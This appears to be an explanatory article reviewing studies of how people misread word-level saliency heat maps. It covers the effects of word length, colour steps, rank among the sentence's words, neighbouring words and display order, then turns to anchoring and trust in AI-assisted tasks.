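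## Do colour and word size change how important a word looks?

A heat map can mislead readers who have no opinion at all about what the model should do, because some of the misreading may come from the display. Besides the strength of a word's own colour, Schuff and colleagues tested the length of the word, the length of its sentence, and its saliency rank. The rank is the word's place when all the words in the sentence are ordered from the strongest colour to the weakest. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* included the same factors. Only word length had a significant effect in all five data collections:

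| Data collection | Word length | Sentence length | Saliency rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| English review study | p < 0.0001 | p = 0.0001 | p < 0.0001 |
| German fact-checking study | p < 0.0001 | p = 0.0003 | p = 0.70 |
| Integrated-gradients study, ordinary heat map | p < 0.0001 | p = 0.23 | p = 0.0002 |
| Wikipedia random-score study | p < 0.0001 | p = 0.43 | p = 0.12 |
| Wikipedia SHAP study | p < 0.0001 | p = 0.98 | p = 0.002 |

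### Longer words

In the English review study, ratings rise with word length up to about eight letters and then fall. In the German study, they rise up to about 15 letters and then level off. Schuff and colleagues attribute this difference to German words being longer, partly because German joins words into compounds. The Wikipedia studies confirm that length matters, but the follow-up reports only test statistics, not curves, so it is unclear whether ratings fall for very long words there.

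The researchers attribute the rise to the coloured area. If each letter's part of the box counts as one unit, "breakfast" at a saturation of 0.5 has 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 units of colour. "Tea" at the same saturation has 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so "breakfast" has three times as much. A reader who judged by the total amount of red would rate this "breakfast" above even a "tea" in pure red, which has 3 units. Area has at most a small effect on real readers' judgement, since length shifts their ratings far less than saturation does.

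If area is the cause, length should matter most for strong colours, because a word with a saturation of 0 has no red, however long it is. The effect of length did depend on saliency in both the English review study (p = 0.0001) and the German study (p = 0.0013), but these tests don't show whether the effect grows with saliency.

Coloured area alone doesn't explain why words look less important as they get longer than eight letters, because a 16-letter word has twice as much colour as an eight-letter one. Schuff and colleagues found that this fall grew steeper until about the 55th sentence and then weakened. They left the steepening to future work.

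The curve might also fall because of the particular long words in the study. All 50 participants rated words from the same 150 short sentences, which probably contain few words of more than ten letters. If readers happened to find several of those words unimportant, the curve would fall regardless of how length affects ratings. The regression accounts for differences between participants and between sentences, but not for the quirks of individual words.

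### Word width in other displays

Word clouds use font size to show how important or frequent words are, and longer words take up more room there too. In *Perceptual Biases in Font Size as a Data Encoding*, Alexander, Chang and colleagues (2018) showed people word clouds with two words in darker grey and asked them to click the one in the larger font. A tutorial had explained that font size is not the same as the space a word takes up.

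In the first experiment, 31 participants judged which of two meaningless strings of five or eight letters had the larger font. When the fonts differed by one pixel, participants were right 86% of the time if the longer string had the larger font, but only 75% if it had the smaller one. When the fonts were the same size, they picked the longer string 59% of the time. The bias remained with real English words. At the smallest difference in font size, 20 participants were right 99% of the time when the longer word had the larger font and 87% when it had the smaller one.

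Two more experiments separated the width of a word from its number of letters. Twenty people compared eight-letter words that differed by ten pixels in width when set in the same font size. At the smallest font difference, they were right 97.5% of the time when the wider word had the larger font and 90.9% when it had the smaller one. Another 19 people compared equally wide words that differed in length by three letters, and scored 98.2% whether the word with more letters had the larger or the smaller font. Width therefore seems to matter more than the number of letters. Schuff and colleagues' data can't separate the two, because their font gives every letter the same width.

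However, participants did not simply pick the word that covered more of the screen. In the first experiment, increasing the font-size difference from one pixel to two raised accuracy in the harder condition from 75% to 91%, even though the longer word still covered more space.

Alexander and colleagues also describe two earlier studies that come closer to heat maps. In one, Correll and colleagues asked people to judge how many words had a background of a certain colour. Accuracy dropped sharply when the size of the coloured area conflicted with the number of words, as it can when a few long words cover more space than many short ones. In the other, Bateman and colleagues asked people to select the ten "most important" tags in a word cloud. Font size, font weight, saturation and colour influenced the choices most. They also examined the tags' width, area and number of characters, but these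 had less influence.

No participant in these experiments judged a single word's importance from the strength of its colour. The results make it plausible that readers of a heat map rate a word as more important when its box is wider, but they don't show how large the effect should be.

### Does a larger patch look redder?

Paint often looks more colourful on a wall than on the sample card. If the same happens with words, readers would see a deeper red on a long word. Otherwise, they may see the same red but be swayed by the larger area it covers. The rating studies can't show which happens, because nobody asked participants how red the words looked.

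Szafir (2018), in *Modeling Color Difference for Visualization Design*, tested a related ability, telling two colours apart. Szafir recruited 461 people for three experiments, showed them simple charts with two coloured marks among grey ones, and asked whether the two colours were the same. The differences were measured in CIELAB, a colour space with one axis for lightness, one from green to red and one from blue to yellow. One unit is roughly the smallest difference people can see under ideal conditions, but on ordinary screens they need several times as much.

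For people to notice a colour difference on the green–red axis half the time, it had to reach 16.1 units on dots 6 pixels wide but only 6.8 units on dots 50 pixels wide. People also told colours apart more easily on long bars than on short bars of the same thickness, but this advantage stopped growing once a bar was about twice as long as it was thick. Szafir compared several measures of size and found significant effects for the longest edge and the ratio of the edges, but not for area.

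One of Szafir's formulas gives an idea of what this would mean for words. For the green–red axis, the difference that people notice half the time is

threshold = 0.5 / (0.0881 − 0.0067/shortest edge − 0.0117/elongation)

The shortest edge is in degrees of visual angle, and elongation is the longer edge divided by the shorter one. Suppose each letter has a box 9 pixels wide and 18 pixels high, and that the height is 0.75 degrees at Szafir's assumed viewing distance. A three-letter word then has an elongation of 1.5 and a threshold of 7.0 units, while a nine-letter word has an elongation of 4.5 and a threshold of 6.5 units.

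So readers should find a small difference in redness only slightly easier to see on the longer word. Most of the gain would come within the first four letters, by which point the box is twice as wide as it is high, whereas English ratings kept rising until about eight letters. Readers can also notice that two reds differ without seeing one as stronger. And Szafir left out heat maps because nearby colours strongly affect how colours in them look. Any link between these measurements and the word-length effect is therefore an inference, and not a very promising one.

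### Length as a sign of meaning

The length effect could also be a belief bias rather than a visual one. Short words are often function words such as "of" and "the", and readers who expect these to matter little will rate longer words higher on average, even if the size of the coloured area has no effect.

The regression adjusts for grammatical role and for how common a word is, so it mostly compares long and short words that are otherwise similar. These adjustments are rough. "Very" and "absolutely" can have the same grammatical role, for instance, but "absolutely" is stronger.

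If readers dismissed short words because they carry little meaning, they would probably dismiss common words too. Word frequency had a significant effect of its own only in the integrated-gradients study, which is some evidence against this explanation. But common words tend to be short, so part of the length effect in the regression could be due to frequency.

Word length and word frequency also interact. This was the clearest interaction between any two factors in the English review study (F = 6.55, p < 0.0001), and the German study found it too (p = 0.005). Box size can't explain it by itself, since "with" and "oven" have boxes of the same size although "with" is far more common, so something about the words themselves probably plays a part.

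The best evidence that the length effect is visual comes from the integrated-gradients study, where the effect disappeared when bars of equal width replaced the coloured boxes. If readers had favoured long words because they found them more meaningful, they should have favoured them in the bar charts too. A direct test would show different people the same word with more or less coloured padding on both sides. Higher ratings for the wider box could not be explained by the word's meaning.

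### From a score to a shade of red

In the hue-saturation-value system, the maps keep the hue and the value fixed and vary only the saturation, s. A screen mixes the resulting colour from red, green and blue light:

red = 1, green = blue = 1 − s

The signals for green and blue therefore fall from full strength at a score of 0 to nothing at 1.

Equal steps in the score are equal steps in these signals, but they need not look equal. The standard conversion from screen colours to CIELAB gives these values:

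| Saliency score | Lightness | Distance from the previous colour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | |
| 0.25 | 83 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 68 | 33 |
| 0.75 | 57 | 33 |
| 1 | 53 | 25 |

The last step is the smallest, and it hardly changes the lightness. Finer steps differ more in size, with 11.5 units between 0 and 0.1 but only 7.1 between 0.9 and 1. Two words at the top of the scale should therefore look more alike than two words at the bottom with the same difference in score. The exact numbers will vary between readers because CIELAB is an approximation and screens differ.

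This may have affected the ratings. In the English review study, they rise steadily with the score except around 1, where the reds are hardest to tell apart. But nobody has tested whether a colour scale with visually even steps would remove the irregularity.

Uneven colour steps can mislead readers who compare unequal scores. An auditor who sees two deep reds might conclude that the words mattered about equally, and miss a difference in score that would be obvious between two pale pinks. Uneven steps can't explain the effect of word length, however, because they don't make readers treat equal scores differently.

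### Very light colours

Some participants seemed to distinguish sharply between a very light colour and no colour, although the scores differ only by degree. The participant who gave a symbol a 1 because it had no colour almost certainly saw a word-sized box with a small score, since the scores were drawn at random between 0 and 1 and would practically never be exactly 0.

A score of 0.05 produces a pink about 5.7 units from white. Many readers might miss it, since Szafir's participants, looking at 18-pixel dots, noticed differences of 5.8 units in lightness or 8.5 units on the green–red axis half the time. About one in twenty scores in the random-score studies should fall below 0.05. The comparison is loose because Szafir tested much darker colours and placed the marks 125 pixels apart, while a pink box lies directly on the white page, where its edges are easier to see.

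Readers can reasonably rate such a word 1, but they go wrong when they conclude that the model ignored it. In a long prompt, fifty words with small scores could together influence the output more than one bright red word, and a reader who sees all fifty as white would not suspect it. Schuff and colleagues recommend studying this further for displays that must show very low influences.

### Does darker mean more?

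People have expectations about colour scales before anyone explains them. In *Mapping Color to Meaning in Colormap Data Visualizations*, Schloss, Gramazio and colleagues (2019) showed participants coloured grids of invented data about alien animals and asked whether there were more sightings early or late in the day. In the legend, dark stood for more in some trials and light stood for more in others.

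According to the Schloss Lab, people interpreted the colours better when darker meant more, on both light and dark backgrounds. When the colours seemed to vary in transparency, people also tended to expect the more opaque areas to mean more. These two expectations agree on a light background, where the more opaque areas are also darker, but conflict on a dark background.

Lightness and saturation usually change together in a red scale, so it is hard to tell which one readers follow. Schloss Lab's *Understanding the opaque‑is‑more bias and saturated‑is‑more bias* (2026) reports an experiment that held lightness constant. People still expected the more saturated areas to represent larger amounts.

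On a white page, the usual word heat map meets all of these expectations, because a higher score makes a word darker, more saturated and apparently more opaque. This may partly explain why readers follow the colours as well as they do, although participants in the rating studies were also told that redder meant more influential.

If a program kept the same box colours on a black page, a word with a score of 0 would have a bright white box and stand out more than a word in pure red. Readers would have to remember that the most striking words mattered least. This is an inference from grids without any text, and none of the five data collections tested it.

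### Compared with the rest of the sentence

A word with a score of 0.5 has the strongest colour in its sentence if the other three words have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but the same shade is the weakest if they have 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. In the English review study, readers gave lower ratings to lower-ranked words even after the regression adjusted for the words' scores, so they apparently judged colours partly by comparing them.

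Some participants described doing this. One gave "Best" a 2 in "Best Electrician in Florence" because the other words were deeper shades of red. Another counted four levels of highlighting in "Absolutely amazing job!" and gave "Absolutely" a 3 because they judged it the third darkest, a rule that, applied consistently, would give the darkest word a 1.

The effect of rank was significant in three of the five data collections. The two exceptions both used random scores and longer sentences than the English reviews, which may explain the difference. In a sentence of four words with random scores, a word with a score of 0.5 has a one-in-four chance of being either the strongest or the weakest. In a sentence of 20 words, it will have between 7 and 12 stronger words about 83% of the time, which puts its rank near the middle. Rank then adds little information beyond the score, and a regression can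 hardly separate their effects. Readers of the German and Wikipedia sentences may therefore have compared colours as much as the other readers did.

This problem is smaller with SHAP scores. If some sentences contain mostly pale words and others contain several strongly coloured ones, the same shade can rank very differently, even in long sentences. This might explain why rank was significant with SHAP scores but not with random scores, although the SHAP study had fewer participants.

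Comparison could also account for the lower ratings in longer sentences. If scores are random, a word scoring 0.8 has the strongest colour in 64% of three-word sentences but only 13% of ten-word sentences. Schuff and colleagues explain the lower ratings slightly differently. They think readers who see many colours expect a wider range, and so hesitate to give the highest ratings because they don't know what the strongest possible red looks like.

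Part of the effect of sentence length might come from how the researchers measured rank. They divided it by the number of words in the sentence, so the strongest word gets 1/3 in a three-word sentence and 1/10 in a ten-word one, which makes it look less prominent in the shorter sentence. If readers simply notice which word is strongest, the regression would underestimate their ratings in short sentences, and the curve for sentence length would have to compensate. This can't explain the whole effect, because the German study found an effect of sentence length but none of rank.

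The effect of sentence length is also the least reliable of the three, reaching significance only in the English review study and the German study. The ordinary heat map in the integrated-gradients study may have had too few ratings to show it, but the Wikipedia random-score study did not show it either, with more participants than either study that did. Longer sentences might leave less room for the effect, since the strongest of 12 random scores averages 0.92 and the strongest of 20 averages 0.95. But the German sentences were also longer than the English ones, and their readers still gave lower ratings in the longest sentences.

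An experiment could settle much of this by keeping one word's colour fixed and changing only the others. Readers would see a medium-pink word in the same sentence, once among pale words and once among deep red ones. The researchers could then add words without changing the strongest or weakest colour, to test whether sentence length matters by itself. They would also need to vary which words have the strong colours, because saliency rank doesn't take into account how close the other words are to the rated word.

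## Do highlights on adjacent words change the reading?

Readers seem to judge a word's colour partly by comparing it with others in the sentence, and the words on either side are the easiest to compare. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* looks at these neighbours separately. Its main example is a sentence about a company "headquartered in New York since its IPO". A reader's rating of how important "York" was might depend on whether "New" is pale pink or deep red. It might also depend on the colour of "since", even though that word isn't part of the name.

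A neighbouring word's highlight could shift a word's rating in either direction. In assimilation, the rating moves towards the neighbour's score. For example, if "York" always has a score of 0.5, readers might rate it 5 when "New" has a score of 0.9 but 4 when "New" has a score of 0.1. In a contrast effect, the rating moves away from the neighbour's score. If "since" always has a score of 0.5, readers might rate it 4 beside a deep red "York" but 5 beside a pale one.

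### Which words form a phrase?

The researchers wanted to know whether it matters that two words belong together, so they defined a phrase using a rule with a grammatical part and a statistical part.

For the grammatical part, a program arranged each sentence as a tree, with words joined into small groups and small groups into larger ones. Two neighbouring words pass if the same group is one step up the tree from both. "New" and "York" pass, while "York" and "since" do not. "The city" also passes, though it is hardly a fixed expression.

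The statistical part uses φ², which measures how strongly two words go together. The researchers calculated it from 7 million Wikipedia sentences. Among all pairs of adjacent words, let a be the number of pairs with both words in the right order, b the number with only the first word in its place, c the number with only the second, and d the number with neither. Then

φ² = (ad − bc)² / [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

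In an invented collection of a million word pairs, "New" comes first in 1,000, "York" comes second in 500, and 450 are "New York", which gives a φ² of 0.40. In the same collection, "of" comes first in 30,000 pairs, "the" comes second in 60,000, and 8,000 are "of the", which gives a φ² of only 0.02. "Of the" is much more common, but its words also appear in many other pairs, so either one is a weak predictor of the other.

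The researchers counted a pair as a phrase only if it passed the grammatical test and its φ² was above the 0.875 quantile, meaning higher than that of 87.5% of pairs. Typical examples are "ice hockey" and "New Zealand". The grammatical test is needed to exclude pairs such as "has been" and "footballer who", which also have a high φ². Because the rule is strict, the results for phrases probably come from far fewer ratings than those for other neighbours.

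### Small shifts in both directions

The regression included a separate surface for each of four kinds of neighbour. Each surface shows how the rating changes with the word's own score and with the difference between that score and its neighbour's. These are the test results for both Wikipedia studies:

| Neighbour of the rated word | Random scores | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|
| Left, outside a phrase | F = 1.50, p = 0.002 | F = 0.00, p = 0.37 |
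| Left, inside a phrase | F = 0.51, p = 0.038 | F = 0.00, p = 0.49 |
| Right, outside a phrase | F = 0.47, p = 0.049 | F = 0.20, p = 0.06 |
| Right, inside a phrase | F = 0.00, p = 0.578 | F = 1.09, p = 0.01 |

When the scores were random, a strongly highlighted neighbour on either side lowered a word's rating if the two words were not in the same phrase (contrast). Within a phrase, a strongly highlighted left neighbour raised the rating (assimilation), as long as the rated word's own score was between 0.25 and 0.75. So a deep red "New" tends to raise the rating of "York", but the colour of "York" has no detectable effect on the rating of "New".

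These effects are tiny compared with that of the word's own colour, which has an F of 580.9. Their size is clearer on the hidden scale behind the ratings, where the highest and lowest values marked on the surface are about 1.0 apart for left neighbours inside a phrase, 0.6 for left neighbours outside one and 0.3 for right neighbours outside one. Raising the word's own score from 0.25 to 0.75 shifts the rating by at least 5 on the same scale. A shift of 1.0 multiplies the odds of a higher rating by 2.7, and a shift of 5 multiplies them by about 150. Most neighbours will have less influence than the gaps between highest and lowest values suggest, because those gaps compare the extremes of the surface.

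Assimilation has the largest estimate of the three, but the evidence for it is weaker than for contrast from left neighbours. With four tests, a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.0125, and only contrast from left neighbours passes. The researchers also repeated the analysis with other definitions of a phrase. In the results they tabulated, p ranged from 0.001 to 0.003 for contrast from left neighbours and from 0.015 to 0.082 for assimilation. When they replaced φ² with the Jaccard index, another measure of how often words occur together, the values marked on the assimilation surface were about 0.2 apart instead of 1.0.

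The researchers suspect that left and right neighbours differ in their effect because of reading direction, since English readers have usually just seen the left neighbour when they reach a word. Grammar could also explain the difference. The last word of an English phrase often carries the main meaning, as in "ice hockey" or "ski racer", and a word with a left neighbour in the same phrase is never the first. Readers may let "ice" influence their view of "hockey" because it describes the hockey, not because it comes first. French usually puts the main noun first, so a French version of the study could help separate the two explanations.

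### A different pattern with SHAP scores

None of the three effects was significant with SHAP scores. However, the colour of a right neighbour inside a phrase affected ratings, which it had not done with random scores. It produced assimilation when the rated word had a low score and contrast when the word had a medium score.

*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* presents this as confirmation that left and right neighbours differ and that phrases matter. That is true only in a very general sense, because the side that mattered inside phrases had changed. Still, four of the eight tests in the table have p < 0.05, and chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. Neighbours therefore probably influence ratings, but it is unclear which neighbours do so on ordinary maps, and in which direction.

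The researchers hypothesize that the pattern changed because SHAP scores depend on one another, whereas random scores do not. If "New" and "York" usually receive similar scores, readers will rarely see a deep red "New" beside a pale "York", and the regression will have few examples for estimating the effect of such a difference. This dependence could explain why the earlier effects disappeared, as could the smaller number of participants, but it doesn't explain why a new effect appeared on the other side.

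The new effect may not be small. The values marked on its surface are about 2.5 apart, while raising the word's own score from 0.25 to 0.75 shifted ratings by no more than about 4.5 in this study. But the extremes of a surface often have the fewest ratings, so the 2.5 could be far too high.

Shuffling the SHAP scores among the words could test the hypothesis. The maps would keep the same mix of pale and strong colours, but neighbouring scores would no longer depend on each other. If the left neighbours' effects returned, the dependence had probably hidden them.

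### Wholes and details

The researchers use a theory about how people judge other people to explain why some neighbours cause assimilation and others contrast. Förster, Liberman and Kuschel (2008), in *The effect of global versus local processing styles on assimilation versus contrast*, proposed that the effect depends on whether people attend to the whole (global processing) or to details (local processing). In one experiment, they brought a concept such as "aggressive" to participants' minds before asking them to rate a person. Compared with people who had not been given the concept, participants led to process globally rated the person as more aggressive, and those led to process locally rated the person as less aggressive. According to the theory, global processing makes people include the concept in their idea of the person, while local processing makes them exclude it and compare the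 person with it.

If the theory applies to heat maps, readers see "New York" as a whole and let the colour of "New" carry over to "York", but see "York" and "since" as separate details and compare them. This is only a suggestion, because the study neither measured nor influenced how participants processed the text. It also doesn't fully fit the results. If readers see "New York" as a whole, "York" should affect the rating of "New" as well. The researchers suggest that right neighbours lead to local processing even inside a phrase, but local processing should have produced contrast, and right neighbours had no detectable effect when the scores were random.

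The theory itself has also done badly in replications. For the experiment on aggression, Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, report an original correlation of 0.43 with 82 participants and a non-significant 0.11 in a first replication with 71. Förster and colleagues objected that the replication's materials might have failed to bring the concept to mind, so a larger project tested both those materials and a revised version. The correlations were 0.03 with 736 participants and 0.05 with 720, neither significant. In a separate *Many Labs 5* paper on this project, IJzerman, Ropovik and colleagues (2020) also report that the pattern of ratings did not match the original with either version.

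These replications covered only one of the original paper's five experiments, and none of them involved text or colour. Readers may still treat a phrase as a whole, but the 2008 theory adds little reason to think so.

A simpler explanation for contrast is also possible, since a colour can look different depending on the colours around it. In displays where each pixel's colour stands for a number, pixels look brighter when the area around them is darker, which distorts the number that people read (Mittelstädt and Keim, 2014). A medium-pink "since" could therefore look paler beside a deep red "York". In *Methods for Compensating Contrast Effects in Information Visualization* (Mittelstädt, Stoffel and Keim, 2014), correcting for such effects doubled people's accuracy in comparing and estimating colour-coded values, so the distortion can be large enough to matter. However, this kind of contrast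 should be equally strong on both sides and should occur inside phrases too. It also can't explain assimilation, so if assimilation is real, at least one other process must be involved.

### When the meaning lies in the phrase

A reader who lets "New" influence their rating of "York" departs from its score but may come closer to how the model works. Suppose a model's output rises by 0.4 when both words are present and does not change when only one is. Shapley values give each word 0.2, and deleting one word at a time gives each 0.4. Either way, the highlights look as they would if each word had contributed by itself, although neither has any effect without the other.

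Word scores can be even more misleading when one word reverses the meaning of another. Suppose a model puts the probability that a review is positive at 0.50 without "not" and "bad", 0.40 with only "not", 0.10 with only "bad" and 0.70 with "not bad". "Bad" lowers the probability by 0.40 on its own but raises it by 0.30 after "not", so its Shapley value is the average, −0.05. A heat map would leave the word almost white, and readers would conclude that it hardly mattered, although it has a large effect with or without "not".

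Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, measure what such scores leave out. For two words or phrases, with f for the model's output, the basic calculation is

interaction = f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

For "not bad", this gives 0.70 − 0.40 − 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.70, so the two words together raise the output by 0.70 more than the sum of their separate effects. The result would be 0 if the words acted independently. Chen and colleagues average this quantity over different combinations of the surrounding words, much as Shapley values do for single words.

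The HEDGE method starts with the whole text, splits it where the interaction between the two parts is weakest, and keeps splitting the pieces in the same way until only single words remain. It scores each piece by how clearly the model would predict the same label from that piece alone. In one example, a negative film review reads "a waste of good performance". LIME, a method that scores single words, picks out "waste" but doesn't show how a positive word like "good" fits into a negative prediction. HEDGE identifies "waste of good" as the most important piece, and its hierarchy shows that the rest of the phrase outweighs "good".

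*Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019) generalizes this by requiring that a phrase's importance not be simply the sum of its words' scores. Phrase scores can also show why a model failed. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes a case in which HEDGE traced a wrong prediction to the model's failure to connect "never" with "fails".

Phrase scores also have limits. To save computation, HEDGE considers only nearby pieces when it calculates an interaction. According to *PE* (2024), which presents a faster method, HEDGE also misses interactions between words that are not adjacent, and a later method that includes them is slow. Neither HEDGE nor the later method uses grammar or meaning to decide which words belong together. The pieces they find may therefore differ from the phrases a reader sees, and "waste of good" does end at an odd place.

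*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* questions whether heat maps should continue to show importance word by word. The way models combine words is a stronger reason to stop than the readers' ratings are. Colouring whole phrases would remove the influence of "New" on "York", because both would share one colour, but assimilation inside phrases is among the less certain findings. Contrast between words that do not form a phrase is better supported, and it could still affect "New York", which would have "since" beside it. The phrase would also have a wider box than either word, which could raise its rating if longer words seem more important because of their larger coloured area.

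## Does it matter where a word stands and when an example is shown?

Moving a word to another place in its sentence gives it new neighbours, but the place itself might matter too. The sentence also has a place of its own in the series of maps that a reader works through. Here are the test results for word position (the place in the sentence) and display index (the place in the series):

| Data collection | Word position | Display index |
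|---|---|---|
| English review study | p = 0.79 | p = 0.0001 |
| German fact-checking study | p = 0.0002 | p < 0.0001 |
| Integrated-gradients study, ordinary heat map | p = 0.98 | p = 0.26 |
| Wikipedia random-score study | p = 0.18 | p < 0.0001 |
| Wikipedia SHAP study | p = 0.19 | p < 0.0001 |

### The middle of the sentence

Schuff and colleagues tested word position because of centre bias. Eye-tracking studies have found that people viewing natural scenes look at the middle more than the edges. If readers do the same with sentences, words in the middle should make a stronger impression and get higher ratings.

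Word position had a significant effect on heat-map ratings only in the German study. The result would survive a Bonferroni correction for that study's 30 tests, so it is probably not a fluke of multiple testing. But neither Wikipedia study found an effect, although both had more participants. The only other hint comes from the bar charts in the integrated-gradients study (p = 0.017).

*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* left the first and last word of each sentence out of its analysis. The Wikipedia studies could therefore have missed an effect if readers neglect only the words at the two ends of a sentence.

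Even the German result may be unrelated to centre bias. The regression counts a word's position from the start of the sentence, so the tenth word is in the middle of a 19-word sentence but at the end of a ten-word one. If readers treat words in the middle differently, the effect of position should depend on sentence length. The German study found no evidence of this (p = 0.69). The English review study found some (p = 0.007), but it found no overall effect of position, and the sentence-length result would not be significant after correction for the study's 38 tests. Schuff and colleagues plot the German curve without interpreting it.

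Reading also differs from watching a scene. Readers usually move through a sentence from one end to the other, and the rating question names a word that they have to find wherever it is. If a long sentence runs over two lines, its middle word may be at the edge of the text.

German would suit a better test because its word order is flexible. "Anna trinkt Wein am Sonntag" and "Am Sonntag trinkt Anna Wein" both mean that Anna drinks wine on Sunday. "Wein" is in the middle of the first sentence and at the end of the second, and is capitalised in both. Researchers could highlight "Wein" in the same shade of red in both sentences, colour all the other words equally and compare the ratings.

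### Ratings that rise over the series

Display index has a more consistent effect. In the English review study, ratings rose in almost a straight line over the series and were still rising at the 150th sentence. In the German study, they rose until about halfway and then levelled off. The effect was also significant in both Wikipedia studies, but the follow-up gives only test statistics, so it is unclear whether those ratings rose too.

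The sentences themselves can't explain the rise, because each participant saw them in a different random order.

The drift makes little difference for a single map. Suppose it adds 0.5 on the hidden scale between the start and the end of the English series. A word with an expected value of 4.9 at the start would have a value of 5.4 at the end, and its chance of a rating of 5 or higher would rise from 44% to 56%. But drift can distort comparisons. An auditor who rates 75 maps from an old model and then 75 from a new one might conclude that the new model relies more on certain words, when only the auditor's use of the scale has changed. Mixing the two sets of maps would prevent this. Schuff and colleagues note that if the drift fades with practice, an audit should include enough examples for readers to get past it.

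The integrated-gradients study found no significant drift in ratings on the ordinary heat map, but it was a weak test. Each participant saw only 50 sentences with that display, in a fixed order, so the effect of a sentence's position can't be separated from the effect of the sentence itself. Experience may still have mattered, because ratings on the ordinary heat map depended on the order in which participants had used the three displays (p = 0.004).

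### Caution, learning or fatigue

Schuff and colleagues suggest that participants start cautiously to "leave enough room" on the scale, because someone who gives the first strong red a 7 has no higher rating left for an even stronger red. As they see more maps, they learn what to expect and use the scale more freely. One participant in the English review study said, "Now I understand the range of red colors better."

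Schuff and colleagues also use this idea to explain why German ratings levelled off sooner. German sentences were longer, so participants saw more coloured words per sentence and could adjust faster. The numbers are compatible with this explanation. An English sentence had at most 11 parts, so the whole English series showed at most 1,650 coloured parts. If the German sentences averaged 20 parts, participants would have seen 1,650 after about 83 sentences, roughly where their ratings stopped rising. If this explanation is right, English ratings might also level off in a longer series, as Schuff and colleagues expect.

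However, participants would need far fewer than 1,650 words to learn how strong the reds can get. The highest of k random scores between 0 and 1 is k/(k + 1) on average. Ten sentences with six parts each contain 60 scores, so the highest will be about 0.98, which is almost pure red. A reader who noticed only the colour of the word they had to rate would see a red that strong after about 50 sentences. Learning the range of colours could therefore explain an early rise, but the English ratings went on rising for another hundred sentences. Participants may have been learning something that takes longer, such as how often each shade appears or how to spread seven ratings across the shades.

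Fatigue is another possibility. Tired participants might look less carefully or settle on a few convenient answers. They should then respond less to colour, which would shrink the gap between their ratings of pale and deep reds without necessarily raising those ratings. Caution should have the opposite effect. People who hold back their highest ratings at first will mainly underrate the deep reds, so the gap will grow as they relax.

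In the German study, the drift did not differ detectably between shades (p = 0.58). This fits neither account well, though a study of 25 people could easily miss a difference. In the English review study, the drift did depend on the shade (p = 0.0001). It should under both accounts, so the p-value alone is not enough to choose between them. Severe fatigue is unlikely in either study, since the series included attention checks.

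Bar charts have a visible top and bottom, so readers do not have to learn the range. Ratings of the bars started high and fell (p = 0.025), whereas the estimated curve for the ordinary heat map rose. If people always began cautiously on a seven-point scale, ratings of the bars should have risen too. This suggests that the rise has to do with colour, but it is only a hint because the two curves did not differ significantly. The heat map with adjusted colours, designed partly to cancel the drift, showed no trend (p = 0.64).

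Several changes to the experiment would help to find the cause:

- **A colour legend.** Participants could see the full range from white to pure red before they start. If they had been leaving room for unknown colours, the rise should largely disappear.
- **Maps without ratings.** One group could look at 75 maps before rating any. If people learn from the colours, this group should start at the level that other participants reach after 75 ratings. If they need practice with the scale, it should start as low as everyone else.
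- **A long break.** Rest should undo the effects of fatigue but leave most of what people have learned.
- **Repeated maps.** Showing the same map near the beginning, middle and end would measure each person's drift directly, although some people might remember their earlier answer.

Schuff and colleagues also recorded how long each rating took. Anyone with these times could check whether participants who sped up the most also drifted the most, which would be some evidence for fatigue.

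### When a system's mistakes come first

Order can also matter because people form an impression of a system early on. Psychologists call it a primacy effect when early information influences a judgement too much, and a recency effect when the latest information does. In anchoring, which is closely related, later judgements stay close to a first impression.

Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, using a tool that searches cooking videos for actions, objects and locations. Students used it to check whether the people in 30 videos followed kitchen rules such as "Carrots are only cut on rectangular cutting boards". Four rules involved things the tool recognised well, four involved things it often got wrong or missed, such as pineapples, and a ninth was an attention check.

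Of the 110 students in the analysis, 57 began with the rules that showed the system's strengths and 53 with those that showed its weaknesses. About half of each group also saw explanations, which marked the video segments behind the system's answer and showed what it had detected in them, with its confidence.

Students who saw the strengths first made more mistakes about the rules (F = 6.55, p < 0.05). Those who saw the weaknesses first underestimated how accurately the system recognised the things it was good at (F = 6.24, p < 0.05). They were also less confident in these estimates. Each effect accounted for about 6% of the variation between students. The two groups' estimates for the things the system was bad at did not differ significantly.

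The underestimation looks like a primacy effect. Students who started with the weaknesses saw the rules that showed the strengths just before estimating, so a recency effect would have made their estimates too high.

Nourani and colleagues attribute the extra mistakes to over-reliance. They argue that a good start led students to trust the system even where it was wrong, and note that students who saw its strengths first reported using the explanations more. But these students also saw the rules the system handled unreliably last, when they may have been tired or in a hurry and so less willing to check the videos themselves. A count of how often students accepted the system's wrong answers would be more direct evidence of over-reliance.

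Explanations did not reduce the students' mistakes or help them predict whether the system would match a video image to a search. Students were correct about 60% of the time with or without explanations, compared with 50% for guessing, but they were more confident when they had explanations.

### The same mistakes in a different order

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found no effect of order on trust. They showed 153 people three rounds of 30 images in which a simulated system had drawn boxes around human faces. The system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 70%. Everyone saw 18 mistakes in total, and only their timing differed.

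Participants noticed whether the system was getting better or worse, and those who saw it improve rated the change more positively. But participants' final trust did not differ significantly between the three orders. Correcting the boxes by hand, instead of just marking each result as right or wrong, lowered trust (F = 7.61, p < 0.01). Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that correcting a mistake makes it more memorable.

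In this experiment, trust was the average agreement with three statements, such as "The system performs reliably". People may act on a first impression even if it does not appear in such answers. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, therefore also measured what people did. In two experiments, 713 people in total saw blurred photographs of faces. A box on each photograph supposedly marked the region that had led an AI system to detect a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place.

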